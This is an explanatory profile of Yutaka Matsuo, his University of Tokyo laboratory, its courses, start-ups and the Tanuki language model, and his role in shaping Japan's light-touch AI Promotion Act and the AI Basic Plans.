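# Yutaka Matsuo and the University of Tokyo's influence on Japanese AI policy

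## Who is Yutaka Matsuo, and what have his laboratory and association built?

Yutaka Matsuo is a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo and one of Japan's best-known AI researchers. His field is deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data and underlies today's AI systems. He leads a large laboratory at the university and has chaired the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), an industry body, since 2017. Since May 2023 he has also chaired the government's main expert councils on AI, beginning with the AI Strategy Council.

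An expert council in Japan is a group of outside specialists that a ministry or the Cabinet Office convenes to discuss a policy. The convening office picks the members, usually a mix of academics, executives and lawyers. Its officials serve as the secretariat. They set the timetable, brief members before meetings, draft most of the papers that the council later endorses, and revise them after members comment. The chair runs the meeting, sums up the discussion and often presents the result to ministers and the press. Councils also tend to leave the last edits to the chair, which gives the chair some control over wording. A chair cannot pass a law, spend money or overrule the ministry, and a chair's name on a report is weak evidence of who wrote it. But officials want a chair whose views companies, researchers and politicians take seriously, and Matsuo had built that standing well before 2023.

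### From web mining to deep learning

Matsuo was born in 1975, according to Nippon.com's profile *Matsuo Yutaka* (2015). *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* (Matsuo, 2025), a set of slides for a meeting at the communications ministry, describes his education and career. He went to school in Kagawa prefecture and earned a first degree and a doctorate (2002) from the University of Tokyo. He then worked at a national research institute, went to Stanford in 2005, and returned to Tokyo as an associate professor in 2007. He became a full professor in 2019.

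Matsuo first specialised in web mining, the extraction of patterns from web pages, links and social media. In *人工知能は人間を超えるか*, his 2016 slides for foreign journalists, he reported an h-index of 31 (31 papers with at least 31 citations each) and said he had chaired the web mining track at the field's main international conference since 2013. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence made him editor-in-chief of its journal in 2012, the youngest ever by a wide margin, and head of its ethics committee in 2014.

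Deep learning made him known outside the field. In the same 2016 slides, he wrote that earlier AI had stalled because people had to tell the machine what to look at. A rule such as "drooping ears mean dog" fails for a dog with pointed ears, and there are always more exceptions. A deep network finds the useful features in the data by itself. His main evidence was the ImageNet contest in image recognition, where the winner's error rate fell from 25.7% in 2011 to 16.4% in 2012, the first year a deep network won. By December 2015 the best published figure was 3.6%, against 5.1% for a human tester.

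He based an industrial strategy on this. He expected machines to develop roughly as children do, learning first to see, then to move skilfully, then to understand language. He thought Japan would struggle against Google and Facebook in information services but had a chance in machines that move, for use on farms and building sites, in care homes and in dismantling nuclear reactors. Matsuo was right about deep learning but wrong about the order. He estimated, with a question mark, that translation with real understanding was ten to fifteen years away. Language models achieved it sooner, while his 2025 slides still list dexterous robots among the technologies to come.

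Matsuo presented the argument to the public in a March 2015 book whose title translates as *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Humans?* According to his personal site, it won the Okawa Publishing Award and a special jury prize at Japan's Business Book Awards. By 2016 he sat on advisory groups at the economy, labour and communications ministries and at the Cabinet Office, so officials already knew him well when he took the chairmanship in 2023.

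### The laboratory as a system

Matsuo wants to turn Hongo, the district around the university's main campus, into an equivalent of Silicon Valley. His lab, now formally the Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory, works towards this through basic research, courses, joint projects with companies, and support for start-ups. A student typically starts with an introductory course, goes on to advanced ones, works as an intern on a company project and may then found a business. Successful founders are supposed to send money and know-how back.

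The lab's research is respectable and growing fast. Matsuo's 2025 slides show 36 researchers in the 2024 fiscal year, up from seven three years earlier, and 50 papers at leading conferences over four years, 18 of them in the last year. A central theme is world models, networks that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. The lab's most influential result, though, concerns language models. According to Matsuo Lab's *Introduction to Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab* (2024), lab member Takeshi Kojima found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to a question raised a model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The 2022 paper had over 2,000 citations by May 2024.

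The courses have grown faster still, from 139 students in 2014 to 12,480 in fiscal 2023. Matsuo Lab's *Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory at the University of Tokyo Expands “GCI World” AI Education* (2026) reports 27,000 students in fiscal 2024 and more than 70,000 in fiscal 2025, with a target of 200,000 for fiscal 2026. The lab offers over 30 courses a year, open to students across Japan from junior high school to graduate school.

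Students usually start with Global Consumer Intelligence (GCI), an introductory data science course with a marketing focus. A 2025 call for students, Matsuo Lab's *【学生先行受付】10月開講・工学系研究科松尾・岩澤研究室主催「グローバル消費インテリジェンス講座」受講生募集！！*, lists 15 online sessions on Tuesday evenings, with recordings for those who miss them, and reports more than 31,000 people taught so far. An English version, supported by Japan's aid agency JICA, began its second round in April 2026 with about 25,000 students in around 100 countries. As prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba announced a plan to work with the lab to train 30,000 AI specialists in Africa. He and cabinet ministers had also attended the lab's intensive course on generative AI, according to a headline on its news page.

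The 200,000 figure counts enrolments, not trained engineers, and many people who enrol in a free online course do not finish it. As a rough guide, more than 2,000 people took the lab's course on large language models in 2023, and about 700 completed it, which is still a lot of people for one laboratory.

Companies come in through joint projects, of which 25 were running side by side in fiscal 2024. With Panasonic the lab worked on an AI recreation of the firm's founder, Konosuke Matsushita; with the self-driving company Tier IV, on detecting and tracking objects in three dimensions; with Nippon Television, on the allocation of advertising slots. Other projects look for early signs of faults in chemical plants and for tiny bleeds in brain scans that can point to dementia. (Matsuo has since joined Panasonic's board, and has sat on SoftBank Group's since 2019.)

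The Matsuo Institute, a company separate from the university, handles much of this work. Matsuo has been its technical adviser since 2020, according to his Matsuo Lab profile page, *Yutaka Matsuo*. Matsuo Institute (2023) gives its purpose as carrying academic technology into industry and bringing the lessons back to academia. In practice, it sells AI development and consulting, from strategy to daily operation. In a recent flyer, Matsuo Institute (2026) advertises that over 90% of its projects lead to further work. The arrangement lets a university group take on commercial work at a scale that professors and students could hardly manage alone. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell the public laboratory from the private firm, especially as they share a name.

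### From the lab to the stock market

"Matsuo Lab Startup" is a registered trademark, and the lab decides who may use it. According to Matsuo Lab's *Startups*, the label goes to companies founded by the lab's alumni or supported by the lab, if they show growth potential and share its philosophy. There were 26 such companies in July 2024 and 35 in April 2025. Two had gone public and three had been acquired.

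Matsuo says he aims for 100 university start-ups a year, and nine in nine months is far below that rate. The University of Tokyo had produced 743 related start-ups by March 2026, 39 of which had gone public, according to its *東京大学関連スタートアップ（2025 年度） 累積創出数は７４３社になりました*. The definitions differ and the lab's list is a selection, but on these figures the lab accounts for perhaps one in twenty. Its influence comes more from a few conspicuous successes than from the number of start-ups.

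The clearest of them is PKSHA Technology. Its founder, Katsuya Uenoyama, worked at Boston Consulting Group and helped open a Silicon Valley office for the games company GREE before taking a doctorate in machine learning at the Matsuo lab and becoming an assistant professor there. He founded PKSHA in 2012, and Matsuo is its technical adviser, as PKSHA Technology's *Profile of Executives* shows. The company develops custom AI with large firms and sells ready-made products such as chat and voice agents for customer service. It went public on 22 September 2017, according to Stoculator's *PKSHA Technology Inc. (3993.T) JPX*, and moved up to the Prime market, the Tokyo exchange's top tier, in September 2024.

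PKSHA's sales rose from ¥8.7 billion in the year to September 2021 to ¥21.8 billion in the year to September 2025, and its operating profit rose from ¥0.7 billion to ¥5.3 billion, according to Envalith's *PKSHA Technology Inc*. In July 2026 the market valued it at about ¥93 billion, which makes it a solid mid-sized software company. Its office is still in Hongo.

### The language models and GENIAC

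The lab released its first large language model, Weblab-10B, in August 2023. The model had 10 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns). The lab trained it on both Japanese and English so that the more plentiful English text could make up for the shortage of Japanese, and called it the best publicly available Japanese model at the time.

Its successor had state support through GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, a programme of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the funding agency NEDO that subsidises the computing power developers need to train models. The lab's project ran from April to August 2024, while Matsuo was chairing the AI Strategy Council. According to NEDO's *多様な日本語能力の向上を目指した公開型の基盤モデル開発・事業成果概要*, the lab took about 200 of the 700 people who had completed its language-model course and split them into seven competing teams, each of which built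 a model of around 10 billion parameters. The winners then built a bigger one. METI later put the final team at 229, with a wider community of over 3,000.

The result was Tanuki-8×8B, named by vote after the Japanese raccoon dog. The team first trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, then copied part of each layer eight times and added a router, a small component that sends each piece of text to only some of the copies. This design, called a mixture of experts, gave the model 47 billion parameters, of which it uses only 13 billion at a time. Starting from copies took less computing than training the full model from scratch.

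Nishizawa, Hatakeyama and colleagues (2025), who developed the model, reasoned in *日本語での対話・作文性能に力点を置いた大規模言語モデルの開発* that web pages look nothing like the questions people put to a chatbot. So they had existing models rewrite articles as questions and answers, summaries, letters and interviews, and added the results late in training. Scores on a Japanese dialogue test rose markedly. The description "from scratch" is true of the network but less true of what it learned, since other developers' models, including Microsoft's Phi-3 and Nvidia's Nemotron, generated some 220 billion tokens (word fragments) of its training text.

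On the automated tests, Tanuki-8×8B was about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had launched well over a year before. The University of Tokyo's release notice, *東京大学松尾・岩澤研究室 GENIAC プロジェクトにおいて、大規模言語モデル「Tanuki-8×8B」を開発・公開*, reports a score of about 7 out of 10 for dialogue and writing, the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.57 on a broader Japanese leaderboard, compared with 0.58 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o scored 0.78 there.

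Tanuki did better in a blind test in which people chose between two anonymous answers. It came fourth of 13 models, behind GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and just ahead of GPT-4o mini. The English version of the notice, Matsuo Lab's *Developed and released a large-scale language model “Tanuki-8×8B” in the GENIAC project* (2024), called its performance equivalent to the top three. The Japanese original ranks it below them and adds that its overall reasoning had not caught up. Even the fourth-place ranking should be discounted, because the voters included members of the development team and, as Nishizawa and colleagues acknowledge, the sample was small.

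Any lead Tanuki had among Japanese models was brief. By March 2025, a 100-billion-parameter model from the Tokyo company Stockmark had scored 8.0 on the dialogue test, compared with Tanuki's 7.23. But the lab had published Tanuki's weights and code under a licence that allows commercial use, along with notes and videos on how it built the model, and a couple of hundred people had learned to train one. For a subsidy meant to build national capability, that is probably a better result than a lead on the test. METI's second round went largely to narrower projects, including models for the anime and pharmaceutical industries, as its *List of developers selected for the computational resource support program* shows.

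### The Japan Deep Learning Association

Matsuo's 2016 slides ended with a call to train more deep learning specialists before Japan missed its chance. In June 2017 he helped found JDLA, which he chaired, to get Japanese industry to use the technology. Its full members are individual academics and companies with deep learning at the core of their business. Larger firms that mainly want to apply it can join as supporting members.

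The association is best known for two certifications. The G test, for "generalist", is a multiple-choice exam that anyone can take online at home. It covers how AI methods work, what businesses use them for, and the related law and ethics, and it suits managers and sales staff as much as programmers. The E qualification, for engineers, is much harder to get. Candidates must first complete a JDLA-accredited course, usually a paid one from a private training company, and then sit an exam at a test centre on mathematics, machine learning and deep learning. By the end of 2024, tens of thousands of people had passed the G test and several thousand the E qualification. No law requires either certification, but employers use them to show that staff know the basics.

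JDLA also runs a yearly contest for students at Japan's technical colleges, and Matsuo heads its committee. Teams build devices that use deep learning, and working venture capitalists judge each entry by how much they would value it as a company. They valued the 2024 winner, a device that blocks fraudulent phone calls, at ¥400 million. Some college teams have founded businesses with the lab's help. One of them, Wavelogy, detects leaks in water pipes by sound and has run trials with the city of Nagasaki.

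JDLA's policy documents are mostly for companies. The most widely used is a template for in-house rules on generative AI, which companies can copy and adapt. JDLA published it in May 2023, the month the AI Strategy Council first met. The template warns staff against typing personal data or trade secrets into a chatbot and explains when using the output might infringe copyright.

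## What have the councils he chairs decided?

The AI Strategy Council first met on 11 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The membership list for that meeting has eight experts, with Matsuo as chair, and several ministers, headed by Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. Hideki Murai, an adviser to Kishida, moderated the meeting instead of Matsuo. Murai also led the AI Strategy Team, a group of officials from the ministries concerned, which was formed the same day, according to Matsuo's 2024 slides. The experts discussed policy in public while the team coordinated the ministries. In May 2024 the team, not the council, wrote the paper on how Japan might approach AI legislation.

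On 26 May 2023, 15 days after it first met, the council published a tentative list of issues, grouped under risks, use and development. The list gave the ministries an agenda but set no rules. The communications ministry and METI then merged their older guidance into the AI Guidelines for Business, brought a draft to the council late that year and finished the text in April 2024. Under the guidelines, everyone who develops, provides or uses AI should follow ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. At the council's meeting on 21 December 2023, the government announced Japan AISI, which opened the following February, after its British and American counterparts.

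The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and their leaders endorsed the results that autumn and winter. Some accounts overstate the council's role by crediting it with compiling the process. A year later, the communications ministry was still handling the talks. According to the minutes of a joint meeting in December 2024, the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), vice-minister Masashi Adachi told members that the G7 had agreed how developers would report on their compliance with the code of conduct. The council's contribution was to recommend that Japan's own guidelines follow the Hiroshima principles.

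### The study group's hearings

In July 2024 the government set up the AI Institutional Study Group under the council to consider whether Japan needed an AI law. The group first met on 2 August, the day after the European Union's AI Act came into force. That act bans some uses of AI and requires checks on high-risk systems before they go on sale. Kishida gave the group four principles, listed in the Cabinet Office's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024): balance innovation against risk, keep up with fast change, stay compatible with international rules, and have the government buy and use AI properly. These principles made a law on the European model unlikely.

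The group heard 15 witnesses at three meetings between 23 August and 12 September. The witnesses included the city of Kobe, the parcel carrier Yamato Transport, the AI developer Preferred Networks, a law professor and a practising lawyer, but no organisation of writers, artists or other rights holders.

At the last hearing, Google argued for relying on existing law and filling only the gaps, with rules for particular applications. Meta, which releases its models for free, did not want to be held responsible for what others do with them. Microsoft asked for more regulation than the group ever proposed. It wanted developers of very high-risk models to notify the government and operators of the computing infrastructure behind them to hold a licence, with a threshold based on the computing power used in training. The telecoms company NTT suggested starting with guidelines, collecting cases of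 harm and making rules binding where those cases justified it. The final report is closest to NTT's position.

Individual members still had concerns. One said that soft law alone lacked force and that the supervising ministries should monitor companies and amend sector laws where necessary. Another feared that exempting open-source models would create a loophole. A third wanted to discuss liability rules next. The group largely left these alone, but they came up again in 2026.

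The group did not meet again until 26 December, when it discussed a draft early in the morning and presented it to the new prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, at ten o'clock. Cabinet Office officials had put the draft together between the two meetings, and Matsuo thanked them for it.

### The case for a light law

The final report of 4 February 2025, which kept the title "interim report", starts from public distrust. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought that current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of 17 countries, and 77% wanted regulation. Only about 9% of individuals in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. The members concluded that Japan had to make AI more trustworthy for more people to use it. The surveys show that distrust was high and use was low, but not that one caused the other.

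The members agreed that penalties make rules easier to enforce, but thought that they could also hold a field back and that lawmakers need time to define precisely what they punish. In the members' view, Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new regulation might deter them from legal research and services. A law without penalties could still have some effect, because it would set out the responsibilities of companies in Japan and abroad. The members concluded that the state should regulate only where it could not expect companies to act voluntarily.

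An obvious weakness of the argument about compliance is that foreign companies supply most of the generative AI that people in Japan use, as the electronics industry association JEITA pointed out in the consultation. The report acknowledges this and says that any rules should cover foreign companies too.

The members also relied on existing law, matching types of risk with statutes that already apply, such as defamation and fraud law for deepfakes, or vehicle safety and product liability law for a self-driving car that malfunctions. The one risk they listed without a law is that humans could lose control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks), and the report has no measure aimed specifically at it. The report leaves AI-assisted weapons development and cyberattacks to the security ministries.

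The members argued that a new statute was still necessary to give a central body clear authority to ask ministries for cooperation, and to give the government a legal basis for requesting information from companies, including foreign ones. They did not adopt Microsoft's threshold. They noted that small models were becoming powerful, so computing power might be a poor measure of risk.

At the December meeting Matsuo summarised the response to risk for Ishiba in five measures:

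1. The government should buy and use AI properly itself, since others would follow its example.
2. Ministries should handle medical devices, self-driving cars and important infrastructure under existing sector and product safety laws, and revise these as AI spreads.
3. For AI in general, including large general-purpose models, the state should write guidelines based on the Hiroshima principles, encourage companies to follow them, investigate malicious cases and keep track of what the main developers do.
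4. Japan should develop technology that reduces risk, such as tools that record where a piece of content came from, while Japan AISI works on safety methods.
5. The government should strengthen the central direction of AI policy.

He asked for a bill soon. In the same half-hour meeting, Ishiba ordered ministers to prepare one, announced a headquarters of all cabinet ministers and took up each of the other measures. Such a complete reply suggests that officials had agreed the contents with Ishiba's office beforehand.

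### What the members and the public objected to

The minutes of that meeting do not name the speakers, but one member called for strict regulation of consumer fraud, citing investment scams on social media that use deepfakes, fake online shops and AI-driven phishing. The member said that swindlers exploit the gap between fast technology and slow legislation, and consumers suffer as a result. The report responds that criminal law already covers fraud, which is true but does little for a victim who cannot find the swindler.

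Another member wanted the government to enforce the laws it already had, starting with recruitment. Some companies screen applicants with AI whose accuracy has no scientific basis, and the EU generally bans emotion recognition at work. Japan had championed the OECD's AI principles, which say people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them, but the member doubted that Japanese recruiters followed this principle. A third member asked what the spirit of the law was supposed to be, which nobody had settled. Others were satisfied with the draft, and one praised its consideration for business. No member opposed publication, and they left any small corrections to Matsuo.

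The public consultation ran from 27 December to 23 January and drew 4,557 comments, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 companies and other organisations. According to the secretariat's summary, the two groups wanted nearly opposite things. Many individuals thought guidelines and existing law insufficient. They asked for penalties, compulsory disclosure of training data, watermarks or similar rules against deepfakes, and a place for rights holders among the members and witnesses. The organisations mostly worried that investigations and certification would become a burden or expose trade secrets, and they wanted clear definitions and rules that matched those abroad. The anime industry body NAFCA was one exception. It wanted the report to treat those who provide training data as one of the main parties, alongside developers, providers and users. The secretariat replied that the text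 already mentioned them.

The council received many comments demanding a stricter law, though these can't be read as an opinion poll because people who are worried or angry are more likely to write. The secretariat answered most comments by saying it had noted the opinion or might draw on it for future policy.

Some comments did change the text. The AI Strategic Council's *Interim Report*, a provisional English version of the December draft, says only generally that existing laws deal with some of the risks. The final version adds criminal cases, including one in which someone made a computer virus with generative AI. It also gives examples of measures the future guidelines might include, such as reducing improper outputs, providing information about a model's risks, and supporting appropriate transparency about training data. The secretariat also accepted one individual's suggestion to list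 the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention beside the risk that people come to harm through conversations with AI, a table row that had been empty.

The secretariat told members at their 4 February meeting that none of this had altered the policy, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). One member said that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights can outweigh short-term innovation. Another wanted independent audits of the new headquarters' work on sensitive matters such as trade secrets and national security. The members then approved the report without objection.

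### From the report to the AI Promotion Act

The government turned the report into a bill within weeks, and Matsuo testified on the bill in the lower house. Parliament passed it on 28 May 2025, less than four months after the members approved the report. The Act closely follows the report's recommendations.

| | Interim report, February 2025 | AI Promotion Act, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | A central body with legal authority to ask ministries for cooperation | The AI Strategic Headquarters, which includes every cabinet minister |
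| Basic plan | The central body should draw up a strategy for safe development and use | The government must adopt a basic plan |
| Guidelines | The state should write them in line with the Hiroshima principles and encourage companies to comply | The state writes them; companies follow them voluntarily |
| Investigations | The state should find out the causes of serious incidents, advise those involved and inform the public | The state looks into cases where AI harms people's rights and can give companies guidance and advice |
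| Duty on businesses | A legal basis for requesting information from companies in Japan and abroad | Businesses must cooperate with government policy, but the state cannot compel them to hand over information |
| Penalties | Binding regulation only where voluntary effort will not do | None |

The Act's weak point is that it requires businesses to cooperate but sets no penalty for refusing. The members wanted a statute partly because investigations depend on that cooperation. The state can still use other laws against a company that refuses, or embarrass it publicly. That may be enough to persuade a large Japanese company, but it is less likely to persuade a small foreign developer with no office in Japan.

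The first of Matsuo's five measures did not require the Act. On 27 May, the day before the vote, the Digital Agency issued guidelines on how ministries should buy and use generative AI.

On 2 June the council met to discuss how to apply the law. According to the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), one member saw the law's lack of penalties as an opportunity, because officials often hesitate to use heavy sanctions in unclear cases and could now raise problems earlier. Ishiba set autumn as the target for the headquarters and a new expert body, and winter for the basic plan and the guidelines.

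### The expert panel and the two basic plans

The new body, the expert panel on AI strategy, first met on 19 September 2025. It has 16 members, again with Matsuo as chair. The government also kept to the rest of the timetable. It adopted the guidelines in December 2025, and the cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December.

By the following spring the panel was already revising the plan. At the meeting of 9 April 2026, law professor Naoto Ikegai observed that Article 16 of the Act, which covers information and investigations, relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. As AI becomes part of the country's infrastructure, he said, the state would need a more effective way to obtain information and give guidance, and parliament should keep improving the Act. Jun Okada, a lawyer, wanted the government to use its existing powers more readily against serious infringements of creators'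 rights. Yosuke Okada, who runs the AI company ABEJA, suggested that Japan might have to make some automated safety mechanisms compulsory. These demands are milder than those in the public comments of 2025, but they also call for firmer government action.

According to the April minutes, Matsuo wanted the strategy to set out how Japan should deal with the United States, with middle powers and with developing countries; what would be expected of students, start-ups, banks, local governments and others at home; and which instruments, from laws to subsidies, Japan would use for each purpose.

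The government published a draft and accepted comments for five days, from 19 to 23 June. It received about 9,000, twice as many as in 2025. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, another lawyer on the panel, suspected that bots had written many of them, which makes the number a poor measure of public concern. Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher, focused more on their content and asked for human rights and the environment to be given more weight relative to national security.

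Matsuo again chaired the panel when it discussed the draft on 26 June. According to the minutes, he announced a new working group under the panel to examine AI legislation and other rules, because the risks from AI and cyberattacks were growing. He assigned an existing working group to study how to measure and encourage the adoption of AI across the economy, and called for more staff in the Cabinet Office's AI policy office. The panel left the final wording of the plan to him, and the minister for AI, Kimi Onoda, promised to review the Act and related rules actively and continuously.

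The cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July, less than seven months after the first. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the quick revision to rapid progress in AI, including the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and to the growing threat of cyberattacks. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) covers deployment, development, governance and society. According to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026), the plan's main new emphases are AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and an "open" form of AI sovereignty, meaning that Japan should avoid dependence on any one supplier or country without trying to build everything itself.

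A companion strategy covers "vertical" AI, which is built for particular industries and public services. On 10 July, the headquarters, under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, discussed a draft that would give 19 fields intensive support, including drug development and police work (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields*, 2026).

Matsuo's panel will share the review of the law with another body. On 7 July the government decided to turn its council on digital and fiscal reform into a new body that will overhaul the legal framework for AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026). Other laws may also introduce penalties. The draft plan mentioned a personal data bill that would let companies share data without consent for AI development that counts as statistical work. The bill would also introduce fines for breaking the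 conditions. In its comments on the draft, the business lobby Japan Association of New Economy (2026) complained that the scope of both the exemption and the fines was unclear.

Liability had meanwhile become the most pressing legal question for companies. In April 2026 METI issued a guide to how existing civil law applies when AI causes damage. The guide left most questions about AI agents for later, and Fukuoka told the June meeting that the uncertainty was keeping Japanese companies from using them. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC called the division of responsibility an urgent matter for industry.

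Matsuo also sits on government bodies for growth strategy and national security, advises the Tokyo Metropolitan Government on AI, and belongs to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

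## What does Matsuo say about generative AI, regulation and risk?

Matsuo gives his own opinions mainly in talks and slides. Since 2014 he has urged the government to concentrate on deep learning, but his views on what AI can do have changed as the technology developed.

### What AI can do

Eight months before ChatGPT came out, Matsuo (2022) wrote in *IT・AIの進化と地方再生*, a set of slides on reviving Japan's regions, that AI was poor at learning tasks that contain other tasks. It was very strong at a single uniform task, such as spotting faulty ingredients on a production line, when it had plenty of data. Driving and conversations in which the machine has to get some work done were harder because they combine many tasks. He attributed this weakness to how deep learning worked at the time. He thought several more leaps were possible, and that solving this problem would allow a much wider range of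 uses.

That was a fair description of AI in 2022, but it is now out of date. By late 2026 AI agents split a job into parts, work through them and check the results, and they often finish software work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. Matsuo did treat the limit as temporary. He was also too cautious about programming. In the same slides he expected AI to take over debugging and leave the creative part to people, but agents now write whole programs.

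On 4 April 2024, at a roundtable hosted by the Japan Economic Foundation, Matsuo predicted "several more major breakthroughs" and said AI would spread through society over five, ten or twenty years. The first breakthrough came within months with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In his April 2025 slides, he reported that two of them, OpenAI's o1 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had taken the entrance exam for the University of Tokyo's medical track, the hardest in Japan. Both passed, R1 by less than one mark out of 550. Agents that can carry out long jobs came next. The prediction has held up well, but it was hard to get wrong because he set no dates and did not define the term "breakthrough".

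By then he had also revised his view of tasks made up of smaller tasks. In the 2025 slides he described agents that find possible customers, write to them, arrange a meeting, take the minutes and plan the next step. In 2022 he would have called that a kind of task AI learns badly. He now expected agents to automate desk work and dexterous robots to automate manual work in factories and homes. The automation of desk work is well under way. Robots are further behind, although in 2016 he had expected them to arrive before AI that could handle language.

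### The strategy of the loser

At the 2024 roundtable, Matsuo said that Japan was completely behind the rest of the world in digital technology, and that most of the products people there use, such as Zoom, Word and the Mac, come from abroad. He said that winners use their current advantage to build the next one. Japan has no such advantage in AI, so it needs what he called "the strategy of the loser", which means continuing to make the best moves and waiting for an opportunity.

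He had made much the same case in 2022, when he called it a follower strategy. American technology companies were spending sums on deep learning that Japan could not match. He compared grand Japanese AI plans to the wartime communiqués of the Imperial headquarters, which announced victories while Japan was losing. The government should catch up properly instead, and look for its chance from there. (His slides put the investment that Microsoft planned in OpenAI in 2019 at about ¥11 trillion, roughly a hundred times the real figure, but the gap was wide enough without the mistake.)

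In May 2024 Matsuo told the AI Strategy Council that Japan had been playing the best moves for a year, using a term from the board games shogi and go. He cited an AI budget of ¥164 billion, up 44% on the year before, and subsidies that covered a third to a half of the main providers' spending on computing power. That December he told Ishiba that Japan had made the best moves as fast as anyone could, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. He was partly assessing his own work, since he chaired the council and had credited it with leading the effort.

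In slides for foreign journalists from about the same time, Matsuo gave several reasons why foreign AI companies were coming to Japan. Because the population is ageing, people worry less about unemployment and the country badly needs the help. Wages are low, especially with a weak yen, and large companies have cash and a lot left to digitise. By his figures, 52% of Japanese companies had not begun to digitise, compared with 21% of American ones. He multiplied these shares by each country's GDP and estimated that the opportunity in Japan was 37% as large as in the US, though Japan's economy was only about 15% as large.

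This is an optimistic reading of the numbers. A company that has put off digitising for twenty years may now buy AI, but it may also put that off. Matsuo also noted that Japan had the third most ChatGPT users in the world, but his study group later reported that use in Japan was far lower than in the United States or China.

The larger problem is that the strategy barely describes what would count as an opening. His only example at the roundtable was a change of administration in the United States. That happened nine months later, and the leading general-purpose models still come from American and Chinese companies. This doesn't refute him, because the opening could always come later, but it makes the strategy difficult to judge.

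### Robots, industries and people

In 2022 Matsuo said Japan should look for its chance in combining deep learning with hardware. He ranked possible uses by difficulty. The easiest need little more than a camera, and American start-ups do well there because they can release software quickly. Harder uses require changes to the machine itself, as a car might change if nobody had to drive it, and the hardest also require changes to the infrastructure around it. He wanted Japan to compete at the harder end, where manufacturing skill matters and there are fewer rivals.

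By 2024 Matsuo was concentrating on data. Developers of language models can draw on the internet, but nobody has comparable data on robots handling objects. His example to follow was RT-X, a project in which Google DeepMind and 21 research institutions combined more than a million recorded episodes from 22 kinds of robot. His lab took part in the project. Models trained on the combined data outperformed the same models trained on separate data.

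He proposed that Japan build a shared platform on this principle. Companies would upload records of what their robots did and sensed, developers would use the data to train models, and manufacturers would pay a fee to build those models into their products. Better models would attract more users, who would supply more data. A year later an organisation called the AI Robot Association was backing the idea. Boston Global Forum's *Advanced AI Technologies for Government 24/7* (2025) summarises a speech in which he presented the association.

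The claim about few rivals no longer holds up well, judging by the robots Matsuo himself chose to show the communications ministry that same month. They were Chinese: a humanoid from Shenzhen, priced at $13,700, and a four-legged machine on wheels that can carry a person.

His other 2024 proposals covered individual industries and were strongest where he knew the technical details. Japanese hospitals keep patient records in different vendors' incompatible formats, and language models are good at converting between formats. He reported that they had almost no trouble with addresses and could convert disease names to some extent. On electricity, he noted that a training run can stop at any time and resume from a saved copy, so data centres could use surplus renewable power when it was available. He also suggested joining Singapore's S$70 million project to build a language model for South-East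 Asia. If the model also handled Japanese, Japanese companies could sell software built on it across the region.

Matsuo's advice overlaps most with his laboratory's work on the subject of training. He complained that only a few per cent of retraining subsidies went to digital skills and AI, and said that at least ten times as many people should take the national basic IT exam as the 300,000 who take it each year. He has particular faith in the technical colleges, whose students already know electronics and machinery. In his experience, these students pick up deep learning quickly, while people who start with deep learning take a long time to learn hardware.

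He compares the businesses such students might found to the neighbourhood electrical shop, which sells appliances and also helps customers with them. These businesses would adapt AI for local companies, charge less than a large Tokyo vendor, and eventually go public without moving their head office. Several companies his lab has supported already work this way, so he is speaking from experience but also promoting his own model.

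### Promoting AI before regulating it

At the 2024 roundtable, Matsuo said that the EU had taken a strong regulatory position and the United States was focusing on innovation, while Japan and Britain were balancing the two. He added that policy had to work for the economy and not only have political appeal.

The AI Promotion Act that followed has no penalties, which puts it much closer to the American end of the scale Matsuo described than to the middle. At the December 2024 meeting, one unnamed member said that the contrast between European hard law and American soft law was already out of date, because both systems were changing fast.

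At that meeting, Matsuo said that the planned system might be the most advanced in the world. He said it was more than a simple choice between hard law, which binds companies, and soft law, which relies on guidelines. He argued that soft law could keep up with fast-changing technology, and that a stronger central body and some power to investigate would support it.

Matsuo was half right. The Act gives the guidelines a legal basis, and the government has been quick to use it. But investigations still depend on companies' cooperation, much as guidelines alone would.

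Matsuo makes a better argument in his May 2024 slides, where he wrote that projects in Japan often stall because no individual is willing to take responsibility for the first case of its kind. For example, a developer may have removed sensitive personal records from its training data without being sure that it caught them all, and not know whether the finished model counts as personal information. It may also be unclear whether renting a server in Singapore brings that country's copyright law into play. Matsuo wanted the government to obtain legal opinions and set precedents that others could follow. This is a good reason to have clear guidelines, and it explains why he does not treat all rules as obstacles. It is a weaker reason to avoid binding rules, since a well-written law could settle the same questions.

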